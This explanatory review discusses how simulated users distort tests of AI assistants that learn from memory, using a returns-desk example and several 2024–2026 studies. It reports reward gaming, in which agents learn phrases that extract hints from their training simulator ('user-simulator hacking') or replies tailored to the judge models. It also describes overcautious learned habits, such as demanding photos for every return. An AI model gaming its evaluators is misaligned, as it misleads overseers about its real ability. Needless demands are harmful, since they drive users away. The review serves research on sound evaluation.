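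Suppose the returns-desk assistant handles 95% of electrical returns correctly once it has learned the photo rule. Before that, it succeeds only when customers send a photo without being asked. If 70% of simulated customers do so but only 10% of real customers do, learning the rule adds 25 percentage points in simulation and 85 with real customers. The experiment understates the value of memory when simulated customers volunteer more information than real ones.

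The same helpfulness has the opposite effect in a complaint. If simulated customers state the photo rule but real ones write only "it came back", an assistant that learned quickly in simulation might learn nothing at a real returns desk.

Patient simulated users can hide the harm done by overcautious lessons. An assistant could learn to request a photo for every return, including jumpers, and its results wouldn't suffer if simulated customers always complied. Real customers might give up. Generous ratings from simulated users also hide errors, because they lead the system to store poor sessions as good examples.

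Conversations with people also fail for different reasons than those with simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. People caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, for example by misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. A system that looks for its own mistake after every failure would therefore be wrong more often with people than with simulated users, and might save more bad lessons like those Nakayashiki found after chance failures.

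In experiments with returning users, simulated users also remember too well. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat twenty. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memory had little consistent effect, but making them answer from only four short notes brought their scores closer to people's. A simulated customer with perfect recall can repeat last month's complaint word for word, so the assistant needs its own memory less than it would with a forgetful person.

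Scores can also mislead when learning changes how the assistant writes. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulated user completed 62.8% of workflows correctly when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when it also restated what it had just tried. The fuller replies reminded the simulated user which options it had already used up. An assistant that learned to write such replies would score higher in the memory run even if it had learned nothing about the job. When the simulated user kept its own record of past attempts, the standard deviation across reply styles fell from 12.4 points to 2.0.

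### Better prompts and the case for simulators

Asking a model to behave more like a person can backfire. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* tested GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks with instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to be less polite, which brought simulated results closer to real ones for some of the groups that the simulation had predicted worst.

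Neither group of researchers rejects simulation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* defends it as a fast, repeatable way to compare many systems and recommends following it with a smaller human test. In that test, people would attempt a selection of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and the experimenter would report whether the ranking of systems and the main conclusions still hold. Agreement between several simulators makes it less likely that a result depends on one model's quirks, but it doesn't replace the human test.

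That argument is strong for learning experiments, which need whole sequences of sessions and many repeats. But the recommended human test compares systems at one point in time, and a test of learning has to compare each system with a version of itself that hasn't learned.

### Models trained on simulated conversations and tested with people

The studies that come closest to this comparison changed the model's weights rather than its memory. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to be a more active partner in writing, coding and mathematics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply. The reward for a whole conversation was

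R = task score − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity,

where λ sets the penalty for length, and a judge model scores interactivity. Training made replies that led to better conversations more likely, so the model learned to ask a useful question now if the answer would help later.

In simulated document writing, the interactivity score rose from 0.46 to 0.92. The researchers then had 201 people write a document with the trained model, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. They report that training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%.

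The satisfaction figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, since it equals the gap between the 56.9% of people who rated the trained model's document "very good" and the 39.3% who gave that rating to the original model's. The published percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, which would give a 95% interval for the difference of about 0 to 35 points. The engagement result is slightly firmer evidence, with 63.8% finding the trained model highly engaging against 42.6% for the original. The training probably helped people, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

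The simulation poorly predicted how the simpler remedy, telling the original model to ask questions, would work with people. This instruction shortened simulated writing conversations by 12%, measured in tokens. Judging from the published time savings, it made the work take people about 6% longer. Some participants complained that the model kept asking the same things.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to ask better questions before generating an image. They removed some details from detailed image descriptions and had a simulated user reveal them only in answer to a relevant question. They rewarded the model for the share of missing details it recovered. With a patient simulated user, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the model couldn't ask questions, the trained and original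 versions recovered about the same share (13.6% and 14.8%), so the improvement came from asking rather than from better guesses.

In a preregistered test, 76 people each described six pictures, three with each version of the model. The trained model produced significantly closer matches with fewer questions and in less time. In simulation, its questions had seemed likely to be more of a burden, because they were 22 to 37 words longer and the number of questions was fixed. People could stop whenever they liked, and evidently they needed fewer questions because the questions were better.

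### When the gain disappears

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a model told to play a user, and the other was the same model after further training on real people's messages from WildChat. The researchers then tested each assistant with both simulators and with a third, trained on newer WildChat conversations and used only for testing.

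The table gives scores out of 100 from judge models. The last row shows how often people preferred each trained assistant's reply to the untrained assistant's.

| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Trained with the WildChat simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| WildChat simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Unseen WildChat simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
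| People | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with role-play gained 20 points with its own simulator, 12 with the unseen one and nothing detectable with people. The 95% interval for its win rate with people is 46.5% to 54.9%, so they may have slightly preferred it, but any gain was much smaller than with the simulators. The other assistant won clearly, with an interval of 54.3% to 61.8%. In the human test, 283 participants compared replies side by side for at least five turns of a writing task.

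Testing with an unfamiliar simulator correctly identified the better assistant but gave the wrong result on whether role-play training had helped people at all. One likely reason is that the judge scores in these tests were also the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to write replies that those judges score highly. On a separate benchmark of real requests, with different judges, its replies beat the untrained assistant's in only 55.4% of comparisons. A test that changes the simulator to check for learning should therefore change the grader too.

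Role-play sometimes works, since Wu and colleagues and Pranav M R and colleagues also used models that merely played users, though their assistants were larger and their rewards were different. In the image task, the simulated user withheld details unless the assistant asked for them, which may have mattered more than whether it sounded like a person. MemoryBench's annotators found its simulated comments as natural as human ones, but its simulated users may still not withhold what people would.

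### Swapping the simulator

Other researchers have changed the simulator but not tested agents with people. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes "user-simulator hacking", in which an agent learns phrases that draw extra hints from the simulator it trains with. The agent's reward keeps rising while its performance with a different simulator falls. The problem was worse when the training simulator ran at a temperature of 0.1, which made its messages predictable, than at 1.0.

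How much simulated users reveal during training also matters. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents trained with fully forthcoming users lost about 11 points when users began to leave information out. Training with less forthcoming users doesn't have to hurt performance with forthcoming ones. Using the study's proposed method, a small agent trained on incomplete conversations scored 84.1 with forthcoming users, compared with 82.3 for one trained with forthcoming users from the start.

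Phan and colleagues trained a simulator on human conversations and on people's own accounts of what they were thinking, including habits such as changing the requirements halfway through. Agents trained with this simulator outperformed those trained with GPT-5.5 across all nine simulators that neither group had trained with. All nine were language models, so they may share habits that people lack.

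Changing the simulator can also raise scores without the agent having learned anything. In *InfoPO* (2026), agents trained with GPT-4o-mini as the user often did better when a stronger model played the user, especially on τ²-bench, where a user's mistake can ruin the task. An experimenter who compared practice scores from the weak simulator with test scores from the strong one would mistake this gain for learning, so experimenters need to repeat the reset run with every simulator.

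### When the users are learning too

People adapt to the systems they use. A regular customer at the returns desk may learn to attach a photo to the first message, which would raise the assistant's scores even if its memory were empty. Most simulated users start afresh each time, so tests with them don't show this effect.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at Cornell University with no simulated users. A person and a model both saw ten abstract shapes. The person described three to five of them, often over several turns, and the model had to select exactly those. If it chose wrongly, the person might write "try again" or describe the shape differently.

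After each round of about 330 games, the original version of the model reread the conversations and judged from the person's next message whether each action had been right. It was not given the correct answers or any ratings. The researchers then retrained the playing model's weights on the actions the original had judged right. Over six rounds, the playing model's success rate rose from 31% to 82%.

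The players also changed over the first three rounds, giving shorter instructions with fewer different words. To find out how much this contributed, the researchers had the original model play alongside the improved one in the last round. The original model succeeded in 33% of games, compared with 31% at the start, so the players' practice accounts for about two points of the 51-point rise and the model's improvement for the other 49.

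This comparison rules out that people had simply become better at the game, but they may still have learned expressions that only the improved model understood. Testing both models with newcomers would show whether they had. A separate check supports the main conclusion. Annotators decided what a person would have selected after each of 1,000 instructions per round, and the share of the model's choices that exactly matched theirs rose from 31% to 53%.

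The experiment also shows that people's ordinary reactions can contain enough information for a model to learn from. The conditions were favourable, because players saw every wrong choice immediately. A customer at the returns desk, however, learns of the mistake a week later and may never come back to complain.

### A test of transfer

In a full test of a system that learns through memory, the returns-desk assistant would first practice in a sequence of sessions with one simulator. The experimenter would then freeze its memory and test the assistant on new returns from that simulator, from a different simulator and from people. Each group would also be served by a version with an empty memory. The difference in performance between the two versions is the gain from practice, which can be compared across the three groups.

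| Practice simulator | Different simulator | People | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | No gain | No gain | The assistant learned one simulator's habits |
| Gain | Gain | No gain | It learned habits that language models share, or what the grader rewards |
| Gain | Gain | Gain | The lessons carry over |

The test should assign people to one version or the other at random, over the same period and without telling them which. That way, any skill they gain affects both versions. The grader should be one that wasn't used in the practice, such as a check of the shop's database. People's ratings should supplement that grader rather than replace it, because customers can be satisfied with a return that the warehouse will refuse.

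Testing with people is affordable. If the assistant succeeds about 60% of the time, detecting a gain of ten percentage points would take about 377 conversations per version (2 × 7.85 × 0.24 / 0.1², using the earlier formula), or 754 for two versions. Chen and colleagues paid about $1.55 per game, and Wu and colleagues paid $10 per conversation, so the test would cost roughly $1,200 to $7,500. Detecting a five-point gain would take four times as many conversations. The experimenter should also divide the conversations among memories from several practice sequences. Repeat conversations with the same person or task would raise the number needed.

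No published study appears to have done all of this. Suh and colleagues came closest, testing their assistants with a new simulator and with people, and comparing them with an untrained version, but those assistants learned through changes to their weights. In the study by Mehri and colleagues, 19 volunteers used a system with memory, but it started empty and learned from the volunteers themselves, so the study tested whether a way of taking notes works for people. Studies have yet to test whether notes from simulated customers would help an assistant serve real ones.
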